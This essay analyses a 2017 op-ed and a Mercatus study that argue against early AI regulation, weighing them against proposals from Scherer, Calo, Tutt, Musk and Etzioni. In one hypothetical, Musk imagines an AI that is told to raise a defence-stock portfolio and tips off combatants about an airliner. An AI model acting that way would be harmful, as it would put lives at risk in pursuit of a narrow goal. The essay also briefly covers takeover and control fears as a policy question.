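# Andrea O'Sullivan's "Don't Let Regulators Ruin AI" and the case for permissionless innovation

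## Permissionless innovation and the first calls to regulate AI, up to mid-2017

"Don't Let Regulators Ruin AI" is a 2017 opinion article in MIT Technology Review by Andrea Castillo O'Sullivan of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. It argues against regulating artificial intelligence as a precaution, as does a longer Mercatus study from August 2017, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, by Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell. The article is still worth reading because people still disagree about whether it is too early to write rules for AI. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), for example, compares waiting for clarity to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up.

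### Who has to prove what

Mercatus is a free-market research centre whose technology writers start by asking whether the creators of a new technology must get officials' approval before they develop and release it. Adam Thierer, then a researcher there, called this the permission question and set out two answers in his short book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014, expanded 2016). Under permissionless innovation, people may try new technologies and business models by default, and the state stops them beforehand only if someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. Any other problems can wait until they appear. Under the precautionary principle, as Thierer defines it, the state curtails or forbids an innovation until its developers prove that it will not harm anything from individuals to "cultural norms" and traditions.

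The practical difference is who has the burden of proof, which matters most when nobody knows much about the risks. Suppose a company has a new system and there is little evidence that it is either dangerous or safe. The company can sell the system if the regulator has to prove it dangerous, but not if the company has to prove it safe first.

Thierer's definition describes only the severe end of a wide range. Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* is at the mild end. Under it, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is weak precaution, because nobody has to prove a product harmless. A meeting of environmentalists issued a strong version of the principle, the Wingspread Declaration, in 1998. It covers any activity that raises threats of harm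 to health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent "rather than the public".

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quoted both texts when he drew this distinction in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). He called the weak versions unobjectionable but attacked the strong one, arguing that it forbids every course of action, including regulation. One of his examples was a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost over $200 million a year. In the worst case the old limit was killing more than 100 people a year, but the new one might have saved as few as six. Spending on that scale also makes people poorer, and poorer people die younger. The most pessimistic estimate he cited was one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost, so $200 million could cause about 30 deaths. Sunstein did not vouch for this estimate, but he needed only the possibility,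 since a principle that treats every possible harm as grounds for prohibition must also count the harms of prohibition.

Sunstein's objection to applying strong precaution in every case is hard to answer. But it supports permissionless innovation less than one might expect, because his remedy is to weigh the risks on all sides, and allowing innovation by default also favors one side.

Sachs (2011) also makes a serious case for strong precaution in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. He treats it as a presumption in favour of regulation that a firm can overcome, and points out that American drug approval already works this way. The presumption can even include a cost-benefit test, carried out by the firm instead of the government. His best evidence is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which took the opposite approach. The Environmental Protection Agency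 had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical, and the Act required no routine risk assessment. More than thirty years later, basic toxicity data were missing for the vast majority of chemicals in cookware, toys and food packaging. A regulator that bears the burden of proof but lacks the data cannot act, and the firm has little reason to collect them. Sachs concedes that strong precaution should not govern every risk, but his point about information applies with some force to any field where developers know far more about their products than officials do.

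### Where the doctrine came from

Thierer took the core of his argument from Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), as Thierer recounts it, Wildavsky attacked "trial without error", the demand that people know how an experiment will turn out before they begin it. Taken literally, the demand rules out doing anything. Wildavsky's less obvious point was that milder versions of it also do harm. If trying new things becomes harder, people will try fewer of them, and existing hazards that a new method might have reduced will go on causing harm. Delaying a medicine, for example, harms the patients it would have helped, though nobody can identify them. On this view, people find out what is safe by repeated trials, and a planner who tries to anticipate every danger prevents those discoveries.

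The argument depends on errors being small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from. Thierer's model of useful failure, Thomas Edison's 10,000 unsuccessful light bulbs, clearly meets both conditions. Much of the later dispute between the two sides was about whether mistakes with AI would meet them too.

Thierer used the internet as his historical evidence. A 1982 MIT handbook warned students that sending email for commercial profit over the ARPAnet, the government network from which the internet grew, was "both anti-social and illegal". Officials opened the network to commerce in the 1990s. In its 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, the Clinton administration said that the private sector should lead and that governments should encourage self-regulation where possible. Where government had to act, it should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal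 environment for commerce". Congress had already passed Section 230 of the 1996 telecommunications law, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and in 1998 it barred discriminatory taxes on the internet. People went on to build search engines, online shops and social networks without first needing a regulator's permission.

Thierer reads this sequence as cause and effect, and the policy very probably did help. But it is an awkward precedent for a doctrine that promises to deal with problems after they arise, because lawsuits are one of the main ways to do that and Section 230 blocked many of them. Thierer himself thinks today's internet would probably not exist without that immunity. American internet firms were free from both prior approval and much of the liability that might have come later, so their success cannot show how well the first freedom works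 without the second.

The book's main claim is that if governments base policy on worst-case scenarios, "best-case scenarios will never come about". Thierer argues from opportunity cost, the value of whatever people give up when they choose something else. People can see the accidents that a rule prevents, but not the products that were never built because of it. He quotes the venture capitalist Tim Chang, who says he runs away from any business plan that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that licenses medicines and medical devices in the United States. If investors behave like that, an approval process can stop a product before any official reviews it. But "never" is too strong. In the same passage, Thierer also writes that fearful policy makes innovation "less likely", and his examples support only this weaker claim.

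Thierer added a section in 2016 on when precaution would be justified, after readers of the 2014 edition kept asking. He stressed that his default of permissionless innovation is not absolute, and that governments rightly restrict the possession of uranium and bazookas. He wrote that precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally not when it is improbable, psychic, distant, reversible or trivial. He said officials should test each case for precaution with a cost-benefit analysis.

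Fears about advanced AI do not fit neatly into either list. People who expect machines to escape human control foresee a catastrophic and irreversible harm, but cannot show that it is immediate or highly probable. Thierer gave no rule for such mixed cases. Elsewhere in the book he asked for clear evidence of "actual, not merely hypothesized, harm" before any restriction, but nobody could produce that evidence in time to prevent a disaster that can happen only once.

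### Three designs for a regulator

When the expanded edition appeared, hardly any law dealt specifically with AI. Matthew Scherer, a practising lawyer, called this a regulatory vacuum. He thought AI might be hard to regulate in the ordinary way because research needs little physical infrastructure, scattered people can contribute to one system, and outsiders may be unable to spot a dangerous feature. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act that would create a federal agency to certify AI systems as safe. The agency could not ban anything, so a company could still sell an uncertified product, but it would face much harsher liability if the product did harm.

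Suppose a program that reads medical scans misses a tumour and the patient sues. Under Scherer's proposal, if the agency had certified the program, the patient would have to prove negligence, meaning that someone designed, made or operated it carelessly. If the program had no certificate, liability would be strict, so the patient would need to show only that it caused the harm. Liability would also be joint and several, so the patient could collect the full sum from any one company in the chain from developer to operator, and that company would have to recover the others' shares from them. If every firm behind a certified system were insolvent, a successful claimant could recover the shortfall from a fund that the agency ran.

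To get a certificate, a developer would first test the system in a closed environment under the agency's rules. Those rules might exclude networked computers, robots, access to a 3-D printer, or machines above a set level of computing power. Tests that complied would be exempt from strict liability. The developer would then submit the complete source code and the test results. Agency staff would run more tests and judge the system against published standards, such as the risk of physical harm, the alignment of its goals, and the means of keeping it under human control. They could limit a certificate to particular settings. If someone later modified the system and it caused harm, a court would determine when it had departed from the certified version, and only companies involved before that point would keep their protection.

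Scherer wanted specialists to make these judgements because juries hear from experts the litigants choose. He would also have let the agency define AI, subject to the legislature's approval, since the definition would determine the scope of the agency's powers.

Scherer's plan falls between the permissionless innovation Thierer favored and a requirement to get approval first. Nobody needs approval to release a product, so the plan is not a prior restraint, a rule that stops an activity before it happens. But a firm that wants the milder liability rule has to satisfy the agency that its system is safe, and a small firm might find the alternative, strict liability for every harm in the chain, almost as forbidding as a ban. The plan's bigger weakness is its handling of catastrophic risk. Fear of lawsuits disciplines companies that expect to be around to pay, and no award of damages would repair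 a harm on the scale that worried Scherer's more alarmed readers. Scherer acknowledged this problem, writing that an approval regime like the FDA's might be necessary if AI truly posed a catastrophic risk.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had made a milder proposal in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, published by the Brookings Institution in 2014. His commission would mainly have provided expertise. It would have advised the agencies already dealing with driverless cars, drones and surgical robots, helped lawmakers and courts understand the technology, and brought the interested parties together. Calo worried that each agency was handling robotics piecemeal, without enough people who understood it. Speaking about a workshop he had helped to organise, he told MIT Technology Review (2016) that the idea was "not for the government to step in and regulate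 AI" but to use other means, such as procurement and coordination among agencies.

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, went furthest of the three. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) he proposed an agency that would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they were, set standards for them, and require disclosure from their makers. It could also block the release of some algorithms until premarket trials had proved them safe and effective. That power is strong precaution in Sachs's sense, because the developer carries the burden of proof, but it would cover only the systems the agency judged to need it. The Mercatus objection therefore applies more directly to Tutt's proposal than to Calo's.

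### Musk and the governors

Lawyers wrote these proposals, mostly for other lawyers. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, took the subject to a much larger audience on 15 July 2017, at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. He had already said in 2014 that he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight of AI. Now he called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and asked for swift and decisive government intervention, as Morris (2017) reported that day in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization'*.

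The e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, a transcript of Musk's exchange with Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada, records his reasoning. Musk said regulation normally comes late: bad things happen, the public protests, and an agency appears years afterwards. Society could tolerate that delay with cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because they harmed some people but did not threaten civilisation as a whole. With AI, he thought, reacting after the harm would be too late. He also argued that a company that holds back while its rivals build AI will be crushed, so no company can slow down alone, and only a regulator can make all of them pause together.

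The competition argument is the stronger of the two because it holds even if machines never threaten civilisation. It requires only that some of the risk falls on outsiders and that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. Musk relied on a hypothetical example to illustrate the graver danger. In the example, reported by GeekWire, an AI told to raise the value of a portfolio full of defence stocks sends a passenger jet over a conflict zone and tips off the combatants that an enemy aircraft is coming. Musk said he did not think this had happened. Thierer thought hypothetical worst cases like this should not drive policy.

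Musk's view of what a regulator should do first received less attention. NPR (2017) reported that when some of the governors doubted whether to regulate a technology still in development, he answered that government should begin by gaining "insight" into the actual state of research. He expected that knowledge to frighten people. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017) quoted him more fully in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* He said the agency would first try to understand AI activity and then make rules to protect the public, which they called an important and overlooked comment. All three were writing for the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had helped to fund and which is concerned with extreme risks from technology, so they had some reason to present him at his most moderate.

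They were right that critics had overlooked it. Hagemann (2017) described Musk as calling for "strict, preemptive regulations" in *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?*, which the Niskanen Center published six days after the speech. By early August, Korosec (2017) credited him with some pragmatism in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*. Musk's own words support both readings. In the exchange with Sandoval, he also said that regulators should make companies pause and let them go ahead once the regulators were convinced it was safe, which is permission in Thierer's plainest sense.

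The request for insight should have been easier for the Mercatus side to accept. An agency that only studies AI doesn't stop anyone from building it, though it might well have to compel companies to disclose what they are doing. Permissionless innovation also requires regulators to make a compelling case before restricting a technology, so somebody in government has to know enough about the technology to make that case.

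## The 2017 op-ed and the study behind it

In 2017 Andrea O'Sullivan managed the technology policy programme at Mercatus and was studying for a doctorate in economics. She had worked mainly on cryptocurrency, cybersecurity and government surveillance, but she had already argued against early AI rules the year before. In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for advice on AI, and *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer and Castillo 2016) urged patience in a five-page response. (O'Sullivan then used the name Castillo.) Much of its wording reappears in the 54-page study of August 2017, which has a third author, Raymond Russell, then an undergraduate. *Save the Robots from the Humans!*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, is O'Sullivan's shorter and more combative version. The argument set out here comes from the study and the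 Reason article, not from the op-ed. O'Sullivan and Thierer defended the same position in *Counterpoint*, their contribution to a 2018 exchange with the AI researcher Oren Etzioni.

### Why officials should wait

Thierer and colleagues begin by noting that AI is hard to define. The label covers spam filters, fraud detection, sign-language translation and surgical robots, and its meaning keeps changing. After funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the 1980s, researchers avoided the term, and people often stopped counting a system as AI if it did only one job well. A rule for "AI" in general would therefore cover many harmless products. A loosely worded law on experimental medical software, for example, might also apply to a social media app. O'Sullivan made the point more strongly in Reason, arguing that because software is everywhere, a federal AI agency could end up controlling "basically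 everything that surrounds you".

This is a good argument against a single statute for all AI, but a much weaker one against a rule for one use, because nobody needs a theory of intelligence to regulate driverless cars or sentencing software. Thierer and colleagues more or less accept this. They want officials to sort the technologies first, exempt the ones that pose little risk, and study the ones that could hurt people.

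Their next point comes from Wildavsky. A rule covers a whole class of actions, so it forbids some useful ones, and officials write it before they know which actions are dangerous. When unsure, officials tend to ban too much. Approval regimes also add delay, which slows the trial and error that Wildavsky valued.

Some critics had asked for inspection instead of approval. The law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale each proposed a version of this. Citron wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, to be able to audit companies' software, and Pasquale proposed a Federal Search Commission that could look inside search engines for manipulation. Thierer and colleagues reply that reading the code may reveal little, because a machine-learning system gets much of its behaviour from data. They add that the public still wouldn't see anything and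 would have to trust a distant, opaque agency that might come to serve the interests it oversees.

The worry about capture is reasonable. The point about code is weaker than it looks, because an auditor can test what a system does without reading its code. The study itself describes such a test. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard searched online for people's names and found from the search page that stereotypically African-American names brought up advertisements suggesting a criminal record, while stereotypically European-American names did not.

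Thierer and colleagues also think existing law may already cover many of the harms. Courts handle defective products, negligence and broken contracts, and laws against discrimination apply to decisions made with software. They quote the legal scholar Anupam Chander, who argues that a biased algorithm should be compared with the biased person it replaces. But they are uneasy when officials propose to use the laws they recommend. In 2016 the FTC announced that it would bring cases where big data practices "could violate existing laws", and they treated this as a threat to innovation. They emphasized "could", so presumably they objected to the vagueness. Still, relying on existing law requires someone to enforce it. They also warn that overly strict liability can discourage innovation, so it is unclear how much after-the-fact law they would accept.

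Thierer and colleagues would try soft law before any mandate, meaning codes of conduct, technical standards and agreed practices that are not legally binding. They had existing examples in the International Organization for Standardization's 2014 safety requirements for personal care robots and the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies formed in 2016 to discuss the effects of their work. To coordinate such efforts, they borrow the idea of a committee from the governance scholars Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach. It would monitor a technology and bring the interested parties together, but would not have a regulator's powers.

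They acknowledge that an agency might use threats to get "voluntary" compliance that no law entitles it to, or that the strongest firms might run the process for their own benefit. They even allow that capture of an informal body might be harder to see and reverse than capture of a regulator. This considerably weakens their objection that auditing agencies can be captured.

The study also reprints a ten-point checklist that Thierer and Michael Wilt, a Mercatus colleague, drew up in 2016, ordered roughly from the least coercive step to the most. Government first declares that innovation is allowed, removes existing barriers, protects free speech, and keeps or widens immunity for intermediaries such as online platforms. If problems appear, it relies on the courts and waits for insurers and competitors to respond. It then encourages self-regulation and public education while social norms adjust.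 New legal measures come ninth, and only for "truly hard problems". The last item subjects policy decisions to a strict cost-benefit test. The checklist doesn't specify how long officials should wait at each step or how they can recognise that a step has failed, and both questions would be urgent if a harm were developing quickly.

### The driverless-car calculation

The most concrete evidence in the study is a projection of road deaths from Thierer and Watney (2016). Their *Comment on the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, published that November, responded to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which had raised the possibility of requiring approval before driverless cars could be sold. Over 35,000 people had died on American roads in 2015, and NHTSA attributed 94 percent of crashes to human error. Aircraft approval, a possible model for NHTSA, typically took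 three to five years, and the Boeing 787 had taken eight.

For the calculation, Thierer and Watney first drew an S-shaped adoption curve, on which driverless cars spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The curve starts in 2017 and levels off after 30 years, when driverless cars account for 95 percent of the market. They then flattened the curve to represent slower adoption. At three-quarters of the original speed, for instance, adoption takes 40 years instead of 30, and more people die because they drive themselves for longer.

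To estimate deaths from miles driven, they assumed that human drivers would continue to kill 1.106 people per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would start out twice as safe as human drivers and become ten times as safe by the end of the 30 years. Total driving would grow by 2 percent a year, and each driverless car would cover 1.5 times the distance of an ordinary one. This last assumption weakens their case, since driving more miles leads to more crashes.

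| Slowdown in adoption | Years until adoption levels off | Additional deaths | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 31 | 15,500 | 500 |
| 10 percent | 33 | 34,600 | about 1,050 |
| 25 percent | 40 | 112,400 | about 2,800 |
| 50 percent | 60 | 378,500 | about 6,300 |

The August 2017 study gives the first three rows, without the yearly averages and without the assumptions about safety and adoption.

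The slowdown rates are hypothetical. Thierer and Watney wrote that nobody could predict how much an approval process would slow adoption, so they showed a range. Their method is useful for estimating how many deaths a given delay would cause, but it gives no evidence that an approval process would slow adoption by 5 percent or by 25 percent.

The safety figures are also less certain than the totals suggest. The assumption of twofold safety rising to tenfold follows a paper by two transport researchers, Daniel Fagnant and Kara Kockelman. For real-world support, Thierer and Watney cited Tesla's Autopilot, which had covered 222 million miles with one American death. At the rate they used for human drivers, that distance would produce about 2.5 deaths. But a system as dangerous as the average driver would still have one death or none over that distance about 30 percent of the time. Autopilot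 also had a person behind the wheel who could take over. Thierer and Watney admitted that the sample was too small to be reliable.

A bigger problem is that approval has no benefit in the model. Driverless cars are treated as equally safe with or without it, so any delay must increase deaths. But testing a car before sale is meant to find faults, and if approval made the cars safer, the lives it saved would have to be weighed against those lost to delay. NHTSA had also suggested that federal approval might make the public more willing to accept driverless cars, which would speed up adoption. Thierer and Watney quoted that suggestion but left it out of the calculation.

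They defended the emphasis on delay with an argument from antitrust economics. People can see and correct the damage when a regulator lets a bad product through, but they never learn what they missed when it blocks a good one, so the regulator should lean towards permission. The argument works well for an overpriced product, but correcting a fatal fault in a car helps only later passengers.

Their other statistic gives their argument little support. They reported that between 1985 and 2015 the cost of producing cars rose by 43 percent and that of civilian aircraft by 167 percent, and they attributed part of the gap to aviation's approval process. But they used the Producer Price Index, which measures the prices manufacturers receive, not their production costs. Those prices include profits, and very few companies make large airliners, so limited competition may also explain part of the gap.

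Adoption has been far slower than the curve implied. By May 2025, members of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association had driven a total of just over 145 million autonomous miles on American public roads. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, based on the death toll and death rate in the 2016 filing, so that total is about 1/22,000 of a single year's driving.

Federal premarket approval cannot explain this, because it was never adopted. Center for Auto Safety's *AV 3.0 Comment* (2018) criticized the Department of Transportation for the opposite fault, a "voluntary approach" based on "unproven assumptions". The group also petitioned for a rule requiring companies that test on public roads to submit safety information. In R Street Institute's *Regulators are eager for driverless cars*, Watney says he had expected "a lot more pushback".

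Older rules may still have held the industry back. Thierer and Watney had warned about these too, quoting someone in the industry who had counted 286 references to human drivers in the federal vehicle standards. According to Reason's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a cap of 2,500 vehicles was still in force in May 2026, and one of two rival bills in Congress would raise it to 90,000. The filing was probably right that regulation could slow driverless cars, but it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the cap and how much from the difficulty of the engineering.

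O'Sullivan's Reason article gave a much larger number, saying that halting driverless cars would allow "hundreds of thousands of preventable highway deaths each year". That is impossible for the United States, where highway deaths totaled about 35,000 a year. It could be true worldwide, since more than a million people die on the roads each year, but she didn't say she meant the world. Also, few of the proposals she was attacking would have halted anything.

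### Europe and the trillions

Thierer and colleagues compare American and European internet companies to show what regulation does to an industry over time. In 2015, 11 of the world's 20 leading internet companies were American and none came from the European Union. They trace this partly to the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which restricted how firms could collect and use personal data. They argue that these restrictions held back the kind of targeted advertising that funded Google and Facebook. Investors then put less money into European start-ups, and fewer of them grew large.

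Each link in that chain is plausible, but the comparison can't separate the directive's effect from the effects of other differences between the two places. Thierer and colleagues report a growing consensus that much of the gap is cultural, with Americans more willing to take risks and forgive failure. A contributor to The Hill who shares their view of regulation credits American success to a combination of light rules, openness to immigrants and plentiful venture capital. American start-ups could also sell to one huge market with a common language. The other nine companies on the list came from China, Japan and South Korea. China's government controls the internet far more tightly than the EU does, so light regulation can't have been necessary for building a giant internet company.

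Better evidence became available after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018, because Europe could be compared before and after the change with its culture and capital markets roughly unchanged. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America Cannot Afford to Be Like Europe in Regulating Artificial Intelligence* cites a study of more than 4 million apps, which found that the GDPR drove out about a third of those available and halved the arrival of new ones. This supports the claim that data rules deter small developers. It doesn't show how much users valued the lost apps, or how many of the apps had been misusing their data. Because the GDPR regulates data handling, the study is also weaker evidence about the effects of requiring approval before release.

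The market forecasts are meant to show how much is at stake. One puts the economic impact of AI at $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion over ten years, based on comparisons with broadband, mobile phones and industrial robots. Thierer and colleagues call its benchmarks conservative, and mention only in a footnote that the consultants wrote it for Facebook. Another forecast predicts that the global AI market will grow from about $126 billion in 2015 to $3.1 trillion in 2024.

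A third figure must be a misprint. The forecast is for revenue from AI in healthcare to rise from $633.8 million in 2014 to "more than $6.6 trillion in 2021", over twice the figure for the entire AI market in 2024. Revenue would have had to almost quadruple every year for seven years. If "trillion" should read "billion", the growth rate is about 40 percent a year, which is an ordinary forecast for a new industry.

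O'Sullivan was less careful with such numbers in Reason. She gave $1.4 trillion as McKinsey's estimate of the value that AI could add in manufacturing by 2025, but in the study that figure is the top of a range for advanced robotics that begins at $700 billion. She also warned that heavy regulation would "rob us of trillions", as though the whole benefit would vanish. Policymakers need to know how much a particular rule would reduce the benefit, and none of the forecasts estimates that. It is also odd that the study relies so heavily on ten-year projections when it argues that regulators can't foresee where the technology is going.

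### Concessions, and the machines that might come later

Thierer and colleagues make an exception for the state's own use of AI. Some American courts were using software to estimate how likely an offender was to commit another crime, and judges considered the scores when sentencing. Critics said these programs were inaccurate and biased against African-Americans. Police departments were using similar methods to choose which neighbourhoods to patrol. Thierer and colleagues think more public oversight of these uses is "perhaps appropriate" because the government is using the software against citizens. They would apply the same transparency to any government contractor. O'Sullivan's Reason article extends the exception to military "smart weapons".

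In a footnote, they also say that more regulation may be justified where the threatened harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic", the same five conditions Thierer set out in 2016. If all five are required, almost nothing would qualify. A flawed sentencing program can put someone in prison for years, but that isn't a catastrophe in this sense. Thierer and colleagues would scrutinise it anyway, so in practice they use a looser test than the one they print, at least when the state is involved.

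The study predicts that automation will make society richer overall but hurt some workers. It discusses retraining, a basic income and a larger tax credit for low earners as ways to compensate them, which is more than a reader might expect from a free-market centre. It cites the estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, but says mass unemployment on that scale is very unlikely. In Reason, O'Sullivan turned this into a claim that even the most alarming study found "the vast majority of workers will be just fine". Frey and Osborne had only estimated which jobs machines could do and had not estimated what would happen to the people who held them.

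Thierer and colleagues write very little about the danger that most worried Musk. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can become proficient in many fields, at least partly on its own, and superintelligence as one that exceeds the collective intelligence of humanity. They call AGI "by no means inevitable" and say that superintelligence would require solving hard design problems. They mention Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the subject famous, mostly in footnotes, and don't answer his arguments about control. O'Sullivan replied in Reason that scientists disagree about whether such machines are even possible, and that "we can always just unplug the machines." She may have been half joking, but the argument depends on people noticing the danger in time and being able to reach every copy of the system.

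Thierer and colleagues could be brief because they expected such systems to be a long way off. Most AI in use over the next few decades, they wrote, would "likely remain weak and highly specialized". They gave the example of a trading program that cannot find a route through rush-hour traffic or suggest three Chinese restaurants nearby. This describes the software of 2017 well enough, but they gave no evidence that the next few decades would be similar, and general-purpose chatbots made the forecast out of date within about six years. Much of their case depended on that forecast, because if every system does one job, its mistakes stay within that job, and a court or an existing regulator can deal with them one at a time.

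## Libertarian allies and critics, and how the objections fare

Other opponents of early regulation also expected AI to stay narrow. Ryan Hagemann, a technology analyst at the Niskanen Center, a libertarian advocacy group in Washington, answered the same White House request as Thierer and Castillo in July 2016. In *Public Interest Comment* (Hagemann, 2016), he asked officials to stop talking about doomsday and to stay out until the prospect of harm became "realistic enough to merit government intervention". He thought AI was at an almost childlike stage and general AI was unlikely to arrive soon. He also thought private groups such as OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, were already ahead of the government in thinking about the long-term dangers.

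### Allies with different thresholds

In principle, Hagemann would let officials act earlier than Thierer would, because he required only a realistic prospect of harm, while Thierer required evidence of actual harm. But Hagemann set catastrophe aside by using the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can estimate the odds, and uncertainty, where they can't. Since nobody could estimate the odds of runaway AI, Hagemann reasonably said officials shouldn't talk as if it were a known risk. He then recommended "dismissive skepticism", which doesn't follow, because a probability that nobody can estimate may be large.

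In his July 2017 reply to Musk, Hagemann predicted that alarm about AI would fade, arguing that fear of a new technology peaks and then subsides as the technology becomes an ordinary part of life, as the car and the internet did. Because a poll showed that most Americans favoured regulating AI, he thought the peak was near. The pattern is real, but he chose examples that support it. Asbestos and leaded petrol also became ordinary, and the people who worried about them were right. Even the car became ordinary only alongside driving licences and safety standards. Hagemann also relied on a White House report that called human-level general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, a forecast that now looks much too confident.

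The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also opposed precaution but isn't libertarian, since it wants government to promote technology. ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes an "innovation principle", which holds that most innovations do good and carry modest, reversible risks, so government should encourage them and add guardrails where necessary. The paper argues that markets, lawsuits and existing law can usually handle other risks, and that regulation is justified when these probably won't be enough and the potential harm is "more than minor".

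Hemphill (2020), in *The innovation governance dilemma*, treats this principle and permissionless innovation as separate approaches, and they do differ. Thierer's threshold of serious harm is higher than ITIF's. They also disagree about nuclear power. ITIF accepts strong precaution there because a mistake could be catastrophic. But Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute, lists nuclear power among the technologies that regulation held back.

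ITIF's best examples are rules that protect someone's business. In 2017 a taxi industry group asked New York to ban self-driving cars for 50 years, citing the jobs they would destroy. ITIF says regulating such cars for safety is "completely legitimate", but restricting them to save jobs is not. ITIF is less convincing on autonomous weapons. It opposes a ban because military research also produces civilian technology. Losing that technology would be a real drawback of a ban, but it doesn't affect how dangerous the weapons are.

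ITIF calls Musk "completely wrong" about AI catastrophe and supports this mainly with quotations from two people in the field. One compares building Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, to building the space station from Lego by accident. The other, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, says there is "no chance" of a machine takeover. ITIF needed better evidence here. It accepts precaution for technologies where mistakes could be catastrophic, so its case against precaution for AI depends on AI not being one of them.

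### Sceptics who wanted rules

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Calo (2017) also quoted Domingos's remark that the real trouble with computers is that they are too stupid and have already taken over the world, but he used it to support more policymaking. Calo doubted an AI catastrophe as much as ITIF did. He saw nothing in current research that led towards the full intelligence of even a lower mammal. He also thought Bostrom's best-known example, a machine that destroys the world to make paperclips, was unlikely because the machine would have to be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal and advanced enough to outwit all of humanity.

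The paperclip reply is weaker than it sounds, because a machine could understand what its makers wanted and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. Calo also observed that the warnings came almost entirely from people outside AI research, but that stopped being true in 2023. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* recounts that hundreds of AI researchers and other prominent figures signed a statement that year putting extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

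None of this made Calo an ally of Mercatus. His main complaint about apocalypse talk was that it took attention away from biased sentencing software, privacy and unsafe products, all of which he thought needed policy. He also distrusted the voluntary codes that Mercatus preferred. A few companies dominated AI, he wrote, and they would naturally favour ethical standards over binding rules because they could drop a standard without penalty. Someone can think machine takeover is a fantasy and still want regulation, so O'Sullivan's joke about unplugging the machines doesn't address objections like Calo's.

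Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also disputed Bostrom's warnings but supported regulation. He had cited a survey of AI researchers against the warnings, and MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* objected that he had ignored Bostrom's argument. He took the side of regulation in *Point*, which Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society, published in December 2018 beside O'Sullivan and Thierer's *Counterpoint*.

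Etzioni would leave AI research alone, since other countries would continue theirs whatever America did, and regulate applications. He offered five guidelines:

- Nobody should build AI-enabled weapons.
- The people who build, own or operate an AI system answer for what it does, under the laws that already apply to them.
- An AI system must disclose that it is not human.
- It may not keep or reveal confidential information without the source's explicit approval.
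- It must not increase existing bias.

O'Sullivan and Thierer could accept the second guideline almost unchanged. Thierer discussed the exchange in *Debating the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a post on Technology Liberation Front, a blog that campaigns against technology regulation. He found more common ground than readers might expect. Both sides opposed regulating AI in general and preferred to look at particular uses. Neither wanted a new AI agency, which Etzioni called "probably unworkable".

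Etzioni disagreed with O'Sullivan and Thierer about whether to make rules in advance. He wanted officials to identify harmful applications as early as possible and assign each to an agency. His privacy guideline would need new legislation, as he admitted, and it resembles the European data rules that Thierer and colleagues blamed for Europe's shortage of internet giants. O'Sullivan and Thierer warned against holding back useful inventions because of "speculative fears of an uncertain future".

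Thierer's argument against a new agency was partly historical. In the 1990s he had a magazine poster on his office wall showing America Online, Prodigy, CompuServe and Microsoft with their tentacles around the online world. If there had been a Federal Internet Commission, he wrote, those firms would have used it to keep newcomers out. Nobody can test this claim, though incumbents have certainly used regulators this way in other industries. But companies can also capture existing agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, to which he preferred to leave AI.

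Etzioni's distinction between research and applications made sense for the software of 2018. It works less well when one general-purpose model serves thousands of applications, because a fault in the model exists before anyone chooses how to use it.

### Whether the choice is a false one

Most people who favour precaution don't want developers to prove that every product is harmless. Rosner and Bakir (2021) made this point central to their case against permissionless innovation in *Governing Philosophies in Technology Policy*. According to *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, the Emotional AI Lab's summary of their white paper, American and British policymakers were adopting language that made precaution sound like hatred of machines. Rosner and Bakir urged regulators to use the word "precaution" openly and to reject the choice between innovation and regulation. Stirling (2016),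 a professor of science policy at Sussex, had likewise complained that critics of precaution often ignore the form it actually takes.

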